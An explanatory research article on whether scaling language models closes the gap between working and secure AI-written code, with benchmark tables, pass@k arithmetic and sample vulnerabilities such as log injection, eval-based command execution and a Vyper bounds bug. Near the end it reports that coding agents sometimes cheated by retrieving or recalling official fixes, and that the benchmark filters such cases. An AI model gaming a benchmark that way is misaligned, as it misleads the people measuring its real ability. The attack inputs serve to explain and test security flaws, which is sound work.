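# Whether scaling models alone can make AI-written code as secure as it is functional

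## Why working code can be insecure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write source code from a programmer's description of what the software should do. On standard test problems, most of that code now works. But some of the working code is insecure. It does what the programmer asked but also lets outsiders do things the programmer didn't intend, such as read other people's files or plant false records. Anyone who checks only whether the program works will miss these flaws.

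### How a model turns a request into code

A language model handles text as tokens, short fragments such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (often many billions of numbers) so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next at each point in a huge collection of text. To write code, the model starts from the request and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it draws one, partly at random, and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the program is complete. The same request can therefore yield a different program each time, so researchers collect many solutions to each task and report the share that pass.

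*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early model of this kind, OpenAI's Codex. Codex was a general language model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It wrote the body of a function from the function's name and a plain-English comment about what the function should do.

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that a model produces the most likely continuation of what came before, which need not be the best by any measure, including security. If most public code that resembles the request leaves out a safety step, the most likely continuation leaves it out too. Current models also go through post-training, in which examples, preferences and rewards shape their behaviour, and many work as agents that run and correct their own code.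 But someone still has to decide what counts as good code during that training, and the usual measure is whether it passes functional tests.

A functional test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer wanted. HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex, has an average of 7.7 such tests per problem, and a solution counts as correct if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues judged code this way mainly because human developers do the same, usually accepting new code once it passes the tests. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) warns that benchmarks that reward only working code may encourage model developers to put security second during training.

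### A log entry that an attacker can forge

Security specialists distinguish a weakness, a type of mistake, from a vulnerability, an exploitable mistake in a particular program. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, numbers each weakness. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, where a user's text becomes part of a database command.

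CWE-117 is a humbler mistake and easier to see whole. Most programs keep a log, a file in which they record events line by line so that an administrator can later work out what happened. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CWE-117*, covers programs that build a log message from outside input without neutralising the special characters in it. Here is a Python function with that weakness:

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
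    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

It appends a line with the time and the user's message. A functional test might log the message "hello" at 09:14 and check that the file now contains this:

```
[09:14] Received: hello
```

It does. The function also passes with a long message, an empty one or one in Chinese. Now suppose that a user sends a message with a line break in the middle (Python writes a line break as `\n`):

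```python
"hello\n[09:15] Received: refund approved by admin"
```

The function writes what it received, and the log then reads:

```
[09:14] Received: hello
[09:15] Received: refund approved by admin
```

Nobody approved a refund; the second line is part of the attacker's message, and an administrator reading the file cannot tell it from a real entry. According to MITRE, an attacker can use such a forgery to cover their tracks or make another person look guilty. If other software reads the log automatically, the attacker may also be able to corrupt the file or attack that software. In *CWE-117*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the attacker types a made-up username that adds a false record of a failed login by "administrator" to the log.

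The repair is one line, placed before the function writes anything:

```python
    msg = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
```

This deletes both characters that can start a new line, so the whole message stays on one line. OpenSSF prefers a stricter version, which rejects any username with unexpected characters and logs the rejected text with its line breaks written as visible symbols. The administrator can then also see that someone tried to insert a line break.

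Both versions pass the tests above, so those tests cannot distinguish them. Programmers derive their tests from the request, which was to write a message to a log with the time in front and included nothing about line breaks. A tester who thought of a two-line message might even expect both lines to appear in the file as sent, in which case the repaired function would fail.

Human programmers make this mistake as well. In June 2025 Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, fixed its own logging code, which had copied the address a visitor requested straight into the log. Django (2025) then needed follow-up releases because some of the logging code still used the unsafe method. The project rated the flaw "low" in severity, which is a reason not to overstate the importance of CWE-117. It is a useful example here because the insecure and secure programs differ by a single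 step.

Models nevertheless leave that step out almost every time. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write code for security-sensitive tasks. On log injection, nearly all the working solutions from every model failed the security test, and the Python samples the researchers inspected contained the same kind of line as the function above. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, attributes such failures to the difficulty of tracing a user's input through an application. That may well be true of large programs, but it is a poor explanation for failures in a three-line function, where the input arrives in the first line and reaches the log in the third.

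### Testing for what must never happen

Functional tests check that code gives the right output for a sample of inputs. A programmer can usually learn a good deal from a few well-chosen inputs, since ordinary users will send similar ones. Security requires that no possible input let an adversary make the code do something it must not do. In a logging program, for example, no message may produce a forged entry. If only one message in a billion does, honest users may never send it, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time.

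The same feature makes security harder to measure than function. Researchers have two main methods, apart from asking an expert to read the code.

Static analysis searches the source code for insecure patterns without running it. According to MITRE, a tool typically builds a model of how data moves through the program and looks for paths from a "source", where outside input enters, to a "sink", where the data reaches something sensitive. In the logging function, the source is `msg`, the sink is `log.write`, and nothing between them removes line breaks, so a tool would flag the function, but only if it had a rule for this flaw. OpenSSF notes that CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, has a check for log injection, while version 1.7.5 of Bandit, a scanner for Python, has none.

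Static analysis can miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on code from GitHub's Copilot assistant in which CodeQL found the weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. Static analysis can also flag code that looks dangerous but does no harm when it runs.

A dynamic security test runs the program on an attack input and checks the result. For the logging function, the test would send a message with a line break and count the lines in the file. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a benchmark of 119 tasks, which span five programming languages and 31 types of weakness. Each task has functional and security tests for the same code, along with two working reference solutions, one insecure and one secure. The secure solution shows that it is possible to pass both kinds of test.

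Running functional and security tests on the same solution matters. A logging function that does nothing would pass a security test because it can never produce a forged entry, but it would fail a functional test.

A failed dynamic test is strong evidence that code is insecure, because the attack has just succeeded. A pass is weaker evidence of security, because it means only that this particular attack did not work, and the code may still contain a weakness that nobody tested for. When researchers report that a share of AI-written programs is "secure", they mean that those programs passed the security tests used. Functional results need the same caution, which is why Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes its functional tests "functionally plausible" rather than "correct".

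### Where the question came from

GitHub released Copilot in June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer" that suggested code while a person typed. It ran on a descendant of the early Codex models. That August, Pearce and colleagues published the first systematic study of how secure its suggestions were. The model they tested is now several generations out of date, but much of the later research builds on their result.

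"Asleep at the Keyboard?" tested GitHub Copilot on 89 short, unfinished programs, each stopping where a naive continuation could introduce a particular type of security weakness. The researchers requested up to 25 continuations of each and discarded those that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. They checked these with CodeQL or by hand and found that about 40% were vulnerable. The largest part of the study used 54 of the unfinished programs, based on MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In that part, half of the completed C programs and 38% of the Python ones were vulnerable, and Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 cases.

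A secure suggestion could differ only slightly from an insecure one. When Copilot was asked for a web page that greets a visitor by name, its third choice was a function that inserted the name into the page unchanged, so code entered as a name could run in the visitor's browser. Its fourth choice was the same function with one added call that makes the name harmless, and both versions greet the visitor.

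The surrounding code also mattered. When Pearce and colleagues asked for code to check whether a user was a moderator, 11 of the 22 programs had passwords or similar secrets written into them. When they added a few lines to the prompt that loaded the database password in the recommended way, the count fell to 1 of 22. They guessed that good practices tend to appear together in the code the model learned from, which fits a system that continues text in the style in which it began.

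Later authors often quote the 40%, but Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which a mistake was easy to make, so the figure does not measure how much everyday Copilot code was vulnerable. In other respects they counted cautiously, looking for only one type of weakness in each program and marking a program as vulnerable only when the flaw was definitely there. More importantly for the present question, they did not test whether the programs worked. A program that created a database record when the prompt asked for a deletion could still count as safe. The study therefore did not measure how much *working* code was insecure.

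A study of one product also could not show whether a better model would write more secure code. A month earlier, Chen and colleagues had examined one kind of flaw, poorly chosen cryptographic settings, in code from Codex models of different sizes. They saw no robust trend with size, which left it unclear whether the models were improving with scale.

Functional scores have risen a great deal since then, and the open question is whether scale alone (more parameters, training data and computing power for training) will make AI-written code as secure as it is functional. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues studied 12 successive models and concluded that it will not, because security is not a by-product of capability and needs separate work. The other view is that writing secure code is part of writing code well, so better models will keep getting safer. Santos de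 Moura and colleagues found some support for this view. In all seven model families they followed, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, although none had closed the gap between functionality and security.

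## What it would mean for scale alone to close the gap

Researchers use both "scale alone" and "close" loosely. Cannavale and colleagues, for example, framed their conclusion as being about "model scaling", but they compared successive releases, and three of the four Llama models they studied had 70 billion parameters. Llama's gap stayed open, but their result doesn't show whether a larger Llama would have closed it.

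The functionality-security gap is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate, in percentage points. The functional pass rate is the share of generated solutions that pass tests of the requested behaviour, and the joint pass rate is the share that also pass security tests.

### What changes between one release and the next

A new model can differ from its predecessor in size, training data, post-training, how much it reasons before answering, and harness. The harness is the software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code as an agent.

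Size means the number of parameters, and larger models take more computation to train. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, restate the usual formula for what size buys, known as a scaling law:

```
L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β
```

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from training runs. DeepMind did this in 2022 with more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the error falls. But L is the error in predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was secure, so security can't be forecast from the law alone.

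Scale includes the amount of training text but not its content. Training on twice as much of the same mixture counts as scaling, but replacing unreviewed code with carefully audited code does not, because it changes what the model learns to imitate even if the model stays the same size.

Post-training can also change the results without changing a model's size. *SecPI* (2026) teaches models to reason about security. Training on up to 437 examples raised the joint pass rate by almost 10%, but the functional pass rate on a general coding benchmark fell from about 60% to 52%.

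Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes extra computation with each use. Cannavale and colleagues switched reasoning off for GPT-5.2 to keep it comparable with earlier versions. Santos de Moura and colleagues left it on for the models that have it, and raised the output limit for most of them from 2,048 tokens to 65,536. The two studies' trends for OpenAI's models therefore measure slightly different things.

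The harness can matter as much as a new model. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same tasks in two harnesses. It had a functional pass rate of 59.8% and a joint rate of 19.0% in Claude Code, compared with 72.6% and 29% in Cursor. The Cursor version securely solved 25 tasks that the Claude Code version did not. On 13 of those, the Claude Code version produced working code but left the vulnerability in. The comparison is imperfect because Cursor served a mixture of "thinking" and "no-thinking" variants during the test. Still, the joint rate differed by ten points between the two runs, though nobody had trained a larger model.

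Strictly, "scale alone" means more parameters, more text of the same kind and more training computation, with the same post-training, the same amount of reasoning and the same harness. A programmer waiting for the next version probably has a looser meaning in mind, that the problem will go away if AI companies carry on as they are, without doing anything special about security. This looser claim is hard to test from outside, since a company may have trained a model on secure coding without announcing it.

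A difference in results between two model releases can have causes other than scale. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 Coder, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. Between the two releases, the flagship grew from 235 billion parameters to 480 billion, but it also became a specialist in code and stopped reasoning before it answered. Its gap between functionality and security widened by about 7 points when the researchers allowed 50 attempts per task. The larger size, the specialised training or the loss of reasoning could each be responsible.

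A newer model is not necessarily larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less computation in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's. It estimates that new post-training methods let developers cut pretraining computation roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. So if GPT-5 writes safer code than GPT-4.5, that is little evidence that scaling makes code safer.

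In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o had a higher vulnerability rate than the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper sensibly does not attribute this to newness itself, since the training data and instruction tuning also changed.

### An experiment that could isolate scale

A fair test would vary only scale. A developer would train models of several sizes on the same mixture of text, with the same post-training recipe, and give them all the same tasks, reasoning allowance and harness (or none). Researchers would then plot the functional and joint pass rates against training computation to see whether the two curves meet, or at least get closer.

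The Pythia suite is suitable for part of this, because its language models differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. Tan and colleagues used it to study a different security question, whether models internally separate normal from malicious inputs to a website. In larger models, the average representations of the two kinds were closer together. This result concerns recognising attacks, and a model could get worse at that while getting better at writing secure code, or the reverse. The same design can still be used to study secure code, since differences in training data could not explain a trend across the models.

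Chen and colleagues saw no robust trend in their early Codex test, but the models spanned only about one order of magnitude in parameters, which is too narrow a range to settle the matter. Peng and colleagues later ran their CWEval benchmark on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The table gives the results for a single attempt at each task, with the last two columns calculated from the published pass rates.

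| Llama 3.1 model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 52.6% | 26.5% | 26.1 | 49.6% |
| 70 billion | 71.8% | 39.6% | 32.3 | 44.9% |
| 405 billion | 69.3% | 36.2% | 33.1 | 47.8% |

When model size increased from 8 to 70 billion parameters, the share of code that was both functional and secure rose by 13 points. The share that was functional rose by 19 points, so the gap widened. The largest model, fifty times the size of the smallest, did slightly worse than the middle one on both measures, and about half of its working code was still insecure.

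This only approximates the ideal experiment. The three models belong to one release, but their post-training may have differed, and they date from 2024. Another pair in the same table is more encouraging for scale. With 50 attempts per task, GPT-4o mini scored higher than the full GPT-4o on function (95.8% against 93.5%) but lower on the joint rate (67.7% against 70.7%). Peng and colleagues took this as a sign that smaller versions can lose security in ways that functional scores don't show. However, OpenAI does not disclose the sizes of the two models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from size.

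*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports another small test. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did about equally well when the prompt asked for secure code. Only Qwen3.6-27B clearly improved on them, but it is both larger and from a newer generation, so the effect of scale is again confounded with other changes between generations.

Comparing models from different companies by size gives even weaker evidence about the effect of scale. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) plots vulnerability rates against parameter counts for open-source models, but warns that the models also differ in architecture, training data and alignment.

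### How to calculate the gap

Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, a pass rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Researchers write the number of attempts as k. They collect a larger number of solutions to each task, n, and count p, the solutions that pass the functional tests, and b, those that pass both the functional and the security tests. The measures that Santos de Moura and colleagues report are then:

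```
func@k     = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)]
func-sec@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)]
gap(k)     = func@k − func-sec@k
CVR        = (p − b) / p
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. C(n − p, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions that all fail, so the fraction in the first line is the chance that a random batch of k contains no working solution. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one. The second line gives the same chance for solutions that are both working and secure. CVR, the conditional vulnerability rate, is the share of working solutions that fail the security test. For a group of tasks, researchers add p and b over the group before dividing.

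Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to one task. 90 of them work, and 2 of those 90 are also secure. With one attempt, func@1 is 0.90 and func-sec@1 is 0.02, so the gap is 0.88. The conditional vulnerability rate is 88/90, or about 98%.

With 50 attempts, func@50 is exactly 1, since only ten solutions fail and any batch of 50 must include a working one. For func-sec@50, the chance of missing both secure solutions is:

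```
C(98, 50) / C(100, 50) = (50 × 49) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.25
```

So func-sec@50 is about 0.75, and the gap has dropped from 0.88 to about 0.25, even though the model and its 100 solutions are the same.

The gap at k = 1 describes what happens to a developer who accepts the first answer. In this example, that developer gets working but insecure code 88 times in 100. The gap at k = 50 has more to do with whether the model can produce a secure solution at all if someone keeps asking. Here it usually can, but a typical batch of 50 would contain about 45 working solutions, only one of them secure, and the developer would need some way to identify it.

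If the model improved from 2 secure solutions to 10, the gap at k = 50 would fall below 0.001, so on that measure it would have closed. But at k = 1 the gap would still be 0.80, and eight out of nine working solutions would be insecure.

The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning that averaged over many repetitions of the whole experiment, it gives the true probability. A simpler calculation uses the observed success rate of 2% directly, but 1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 gives 0.64 instead of 0.75, and Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives too low a figure on average. Even with the unbiased formula, the estimate from a single experiment can be well off. With one secure solution among the 100, func-sec@50 would be 0.50, and with three it would be 0.88, so one secure sample more or less makes a large difference on a single task. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this variation.

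### One pair of models, two verdicts

*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), from the security company Endor Labs, reports results for two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on coding tasks from real projects. Each model made one attempt per task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has the same name as the 2021 model. The secure shares in the last row are from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

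| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | 67.6% | 82.1% | +14.5 |
| Joint pass rate | 20.1% | 34.1% | +14.0 |
| Gap (points) | 47.5 | 48.0 | +0.5 |
| Secure share of working patches | 29.7% | 41.5% | +11.8 |

Astra did not improve on Sol when measured by the gap. The half-point difference is one task in 200, well within the two or three points by which scores can vary between runs, according to Plate (2026) in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*. Astra was clearly better when measured by the secure share, since 58% of its working patches left the vulnerability open, compared with 70% of Sol's.

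Both verdicts are arithmetically right, because with one attempt per task the gap is the functional pass rate multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate (the share of working patches that are insecure). That is 0.676 × 0.703 for Sol and 0.821 × 0.585 for Astra, and both come to about 0.48, or 48 points. Astra wrote more working patches, but a smaller share of them were insecure, so the gap stayed about the same. If Astra's working patches had been no more secure than Sol's, the gap would have grown to about 58 points.

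Which figure matters depends on what happens to the code. A company that merges every working patch would get about 48 vulnerable patches per 100 tasks from either model, though it would get a larger number of secure patches from Astra. A reviewer who sees only the working patches would find fewer vulnerable ones per hundred from Astra. This saves less work than it seems to because, as Haynes points out, nobody can tell which patches are secure without checking them all.

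The secure share also has a weakness, because Astra solved tasks on which Sol produced nothing that worked, so the two shares cover different sets of tasks. If secure solutions happened to be easy to find for the additional tasks, the share would rise even if Astra were no more careful on the tasks both models solved. The published totals cannot rule this out.

Neither figure isolates the effect of scale, even though the harness was nominally the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and alignment. OpenAI updated Codex alongside it. In Compagna's test, Astra used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Sol and took about 1.8 times as long per task. Some of the improvement may come from a larger model, but some may come from more reading and searching before Astra wrote the patch.

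### When the gap counts as closed

At least three different claims hide behind the idea that scale will make AI-written code secure.

The most modest claim is that security improves with scale, meaning that larger models have higher joint pass rates. This could remain true without the gap ever shrinking. Between Llama's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, for example, the joint pass rate rose but the gap did not shrink.

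A stronger claim is that security improves faster than function, which would narrow the gap. From Sol to Astra, the joint rate rose less than the functional rate in percentage points (14.0 against 14.5) but much more in proportion (70% against 21%). Anyone who says that security is "catching up" therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

The even stronger claim in the question is that the joint rate reaches the functional rate, so that practically all working code is also secure. The gap at k = 1 and the conditional vulnerability rate are then both zero. A narrowing gap does not guarantee this, because it can level off above zero. If models learned to avoid every weakness except log injection, the gap would shrink a great deal but then stop, because some working code would still be vulnerable to log injection.

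The middle claim also becomes easier to satisfy as functional scores approach 100%. A model that already passes 95% of its functional tests can gain at most 5 points there, so any joint gain above 5 points must narrow the gap. With the same joint gain, a model at 60% could see its gap widen, because its functional score could rise by more.

Google's flagship models show the effect within a single study. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the functional rate at k = 1 rose from 69% to 94% over three versions, but the joint rate rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed. At k = 50, where function had less room to improve, the gap narrowed by about 11 points. Cannavale and colleagues used 10 attempts per task, and most of their models already had functional rates above 90% at that setting. Some of the narrowing they reported therefore reflects tasks that had become too easy to reveal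 differences in function between the models. The security gains were real, but the same gains might not have narrowed the gap on harder tasks.

A gap can also be small because little of the code works, and a model that never produced working code would have no gap at all. Plate tested GPT-5.5 in two harnesses and found a gap of 64 points in Cursor and 41 in Codex. The gap was smaller in Codex because less of the code worked. Codex had a functional rate of 61.5%, against 87.2% for Cursor, and its joint pass rate was also slightly lower, at 20.1% against 23.5%. Endor Labs later rescored both runs for its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which changed the gaps to 61 and 40 points but not the overall pattern.

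At the other extreme, where every solution works, the gap at k = 1 equals the conditional vulnerability rate. Astra, at 82%, was still some way from that point.

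## How wide the gap is in applications and real projects

CWEval, the benchmark on which the Llama models had gaps of 26 to 33 points, tests models on short pieces of code. Developers now also ask models for whole applications and for new features in large existing projects. Researchers have found a wide gap in both settings, but joint pass rates differ greatly between benchmarks. Models from early 2025 reached 37% on one benchmark, while newer models reached at most 12.5% on another.

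### Attacking finished web applications

A website's backend is the part that runs on a server, stores data and answers requests from anyone on the internet. In *BAXBENCH*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete backends and then ran attacks against them. They described 28 applications, including a forum and a shopping cart, and asked for each one in 14 programming frameworks across six languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

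One of the applications is a calculator. A user sends it a sum and it returns the answer. In Python a model can write the core of it in two lines:

```python
def compute(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

The functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and expects 5, which this code returns. But `eval` runs any Python expression it receives, so an attacker can send a command instead of a sum, and the server will run it. BaxBench tries this attack and also sends `10**10**10`, a number with ten billion digits, to see whether a single request can tie up the server.

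Security experts wrote the attacks and refined them on solutions written by people and by GPT-4o. Some attacks use only requests that any visitor could send. Others use data the application produces, for instance by trying to crack the passwords in its database. The attacks on each application cover 3.3 types of weakness on average, and a solution counts as secure only if none of them succeeds.

Vero and colleagues tested 11 models. The table shows five of them, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

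| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 61% | 37% | 24 | 39% |
| OpenAI o1 | 62% | 31% | 31 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 34% | 22 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 23 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 9% | 13 | 59% |

Vero and colleagues summarise these results as around half of the working programs being exploitable. That is fair as an average, but the share was closer to two in five for some of the strongest models. Llama has the smallest gap in the table because so few of its programs worked, yet it also has the largest share of insecure code. AI companies have replaced all these models several times since, so the scores show how wide the gap was in early 2025, not how wide it is now.

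The joint rates are upper limits, because a failed attack is only weak evidence that code is secure. The 392 tasks also have limited variety. They consist of the same 28 applications repeated in 14 frameworks, so a model that misjudges one application can fail 14 tasks. Each application is small, with about two API endpoints, and the model writes it from scratch, so it never has to fit its code into an existing project.

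### Feature requests that once went wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that harder case in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI agent write software with little supervision.) Their benchmark, SusVibes, consists of requests for new features in real open-source Python projects. A human programmer had once written a working but vulnerable version of each feature.

Zhao and colleagues built each task from a recorded change in which a project's developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. They went back to the version just before the fix and had an AI agent delete the whole vulnerable feature. A second agent wrote a request describing what the missing code should do, without hinting at how to do it. The agent being tested gets the project and this request. The project's older tests then check whether its code works, and the tests added with the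 fix check whether it is secure.

The researchers checked the tests by running them on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail both the functional and the security tests. The vulnerable human-written version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

The researchers chose only tasks for which the original programmers had written working but insecure code, so that code has a functional pass rate of 100% and a joint pass rate of 0%. An agent with a joint rate of 10% does better than those programmers on these tasks, but only because of this selection. SusVibes therefore can't show whether agents are more or less careful than human programmers.

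One task, taken from Django, is to write a function that checks a typed password against the stored one. The secure version takes about the same time whatever the state of the account. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that returned immediately if the account had no usable password. It gave the right answer, but an attacker could use a script to measure the difference in response time and work out which usernames exist.

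The projects average 162,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change 172 lines on average. Zhao and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-Agent harness had the highest functional rate, 61.0%, but its joint rate was only 10.5%. The gap was 50.5 points, and 83% of the working solutions were insecure. The highest joint rate, 12.5%, came from the same model in the OpenHands harness. All the agents received a general reminder to pay attention to security.

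Zhao and colleagues also compared the three models on only the tasks that all three had solved functionally, which avoids comparing them on different tasks. Of these 29 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 8 securely (27.6%), Kimi K2 solved 6 (20.7%) and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 5 (17.2%). Zhao and colleagues conclude that Gemini was the most secure model, but a difference of three tasks is too small to rank the models.

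A revised version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. It has 186 tasks instead of 200, and Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-Agent now produces functional solutions for 57% of tasks and solutions that are both functional and secure for 11.8%. The agent went from 122 working solutions, 21 of them secure, to about 106, 22 of them secure. Dropping tasks can't add a secure solution, so the researchers must have done more than delete 14 tasks. The benchmark's slides support this conclusion, since Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) list fewer projects than before (100, down from 108) but more types of weakness (79, up from 77).

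Unreliable tests may be part of the reason. Endor Labs, which uses SusVibes for its own leaderboard, reported in June 2026 that the SusVibes team had released a strengthened dataset after reviews found ambiguous test results. The revision narrows the gap from 50.5 points to about 45 and lowers the insecure share of working code from 83% to 79%. These changes are too small to affect whether a reader should trust an agent's code.

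The more serious weakness is that the vulnerabilities and their repairs are public, so a model may have seen the answers during training. The tasks also cover only Python. SecureVibeBench extends the measurement to C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves and can easily read or write past the end of a piece of data. Its best agent produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of 105 tasks. This rate combines correctness and security, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to security.

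In Kabanov's July 2026 study of more recent models, 83–95% of solutions were functional, but only 24–36% were both functional and secure, a gap of at least 47 points for every model. Checkmarx, which funded the study, sells code-scanning tools and so has an interest in such a result. The figures are close to those of the Agent Security League, but Endor Labs, which runs the League, has a similar interest.

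### From 8% to 37% in the Agent Security League

The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra comes from the Agent Security League, a leaderboard that tests commercial coding agents on SusVibes tasks and keeps adding new models. Endor Labs, which runs the leaderboard, sells security products, including one for coding agents, so it benefits if agents look unsafe. But the tasks come from university researchers, and the security tests come from the projects' own developers.

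In February 2026, the results looked much like those of Zhao and colleagues. Endor Labs reported that seven of the nine agents tested that month had joint rates under 10%, and that the best, GPT-5.3 in Cursor, had 14.5%. GPT-5.4 in Codex reached 21.8% in March, and GPT-5.5 in Cursor reached 24.0% in April. In June, Compagna reported 29% for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor.

Those leaders ran in different harnesses, so the next table shows results for Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in the same harness, Claude Code. The gap and the secure share are calculated from the published rates, all of which exclude solutions that Endor Labs judged to be cheating.

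| Tested in 2026 | Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Gap (points) | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60.3 | 12% |
| March | Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6 | 14% |
| April | Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 59.7 | 22% |
| May | Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2 | 20% |
| June | Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7 | 32% |
| By September | Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3 | 44% |
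| September | Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8 | 43% |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 27.9 | 57% |

The joint rate more than quadrupled in nine months, but the gap between the functional and joint rates narrowed less steadily. It stayed near 60 points or above until May, then fell to about 41. It widened to 50 with Fable 5.1, whose functional rate was 13.5 points higher than Opus 5's but whose joint rate was only 5 points higher. The drop to 28 in November looks like the largest so far, but much of it may come from the scoring.

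The share of working patches that were secure rose from about one in eight in February to three in seven by September. Haynes noticed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had similar shares, 42.9% and 41.5%, even though they came from different companies and ran in different harnesses. He suggested that this looked more like a property of the problem than a weakness of one model. Two months later Fable 5.2 reached 57%, so any ceiling near 42% didn't last, unless the scoring also explains that rise.

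### Two lines in the wrong order

A task from the compiler for Vyper best shows what these agents miss. Vyper is a language for programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, and the compiler translates them into instructions a machine can run.

In Vyper, a list of variable length is stored with its length first and its items after it. Before a program reads an item, it checks the item's position against the length. Suppose that the list `a` has one item and a programmer writes:

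```python
a = [a[0], a[1], a[2]]
```

The old list has no `a[1]` or `a[2]`, so the program should stop with an error. But the vulnerable compiler produced instructions that stored the new length, 3, before copying the items. When the program tried to read `a[1]`, it compared the position with a length of 3 instead of 1. The check passed, and the program read memory outside the list. The same mistake could also let a program write there.

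The fix is to copy the items before storing the length, which means putting two lines of the compiler's source code in the right order. Haynes points out that every functional test in the project still passes when the lines are in the wrong order. Hardly anyone would write the line above on purpose except to attack the program.

Fable 5.1 was the only agent on the leaderboard to solve this task securely. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that it spent about 90 turns reading the compiler's code before writing anything, and that the whole task took 24 minutes and 153 tool calls. Unlike the official repair, its solution copies the items one by one, but it also stores the length last and passes all eight tests for the flaw.

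Another task that only Fable 5.1 solved also depends on the order of steps. The html-sanitizer library removes dangerous markup from text before a website displays it. The vulnerable version cleaned the text first and then converted unusual characters to ordinary ones. An attacker could write a script using the wide forms of letters and brackets common in East Asian text. The cleaning step did not remove them, and the conversion then turned them into a working script. Fable 5.1 converted the characters before cleaning, as the official repair does, and also removed control characters, which the official repair leaves in.

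### When the model remembers the answer

Both of those repairs are public, as are the others in SusVibes, so a model trained on a repair may reproduce it from memory. A memorized repair is poor evidence of how an agent will handle new code, for which no repair exists yet.

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the League looks for this. The instructions forbid agents to search the web or the project's history for the official repair, or to recover it in any other way. Software then examines each agent's actions and compares its code with the repair, and a language model judges the suspicious cases. Similar logic isn't enough evidence, since two people can solve a problem in the same way. The checks look for details that no one could derive from the task, such as long comments copied word for word, typos from the original, or the public catalogue number of a vulnerability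 that wasn't in the task.

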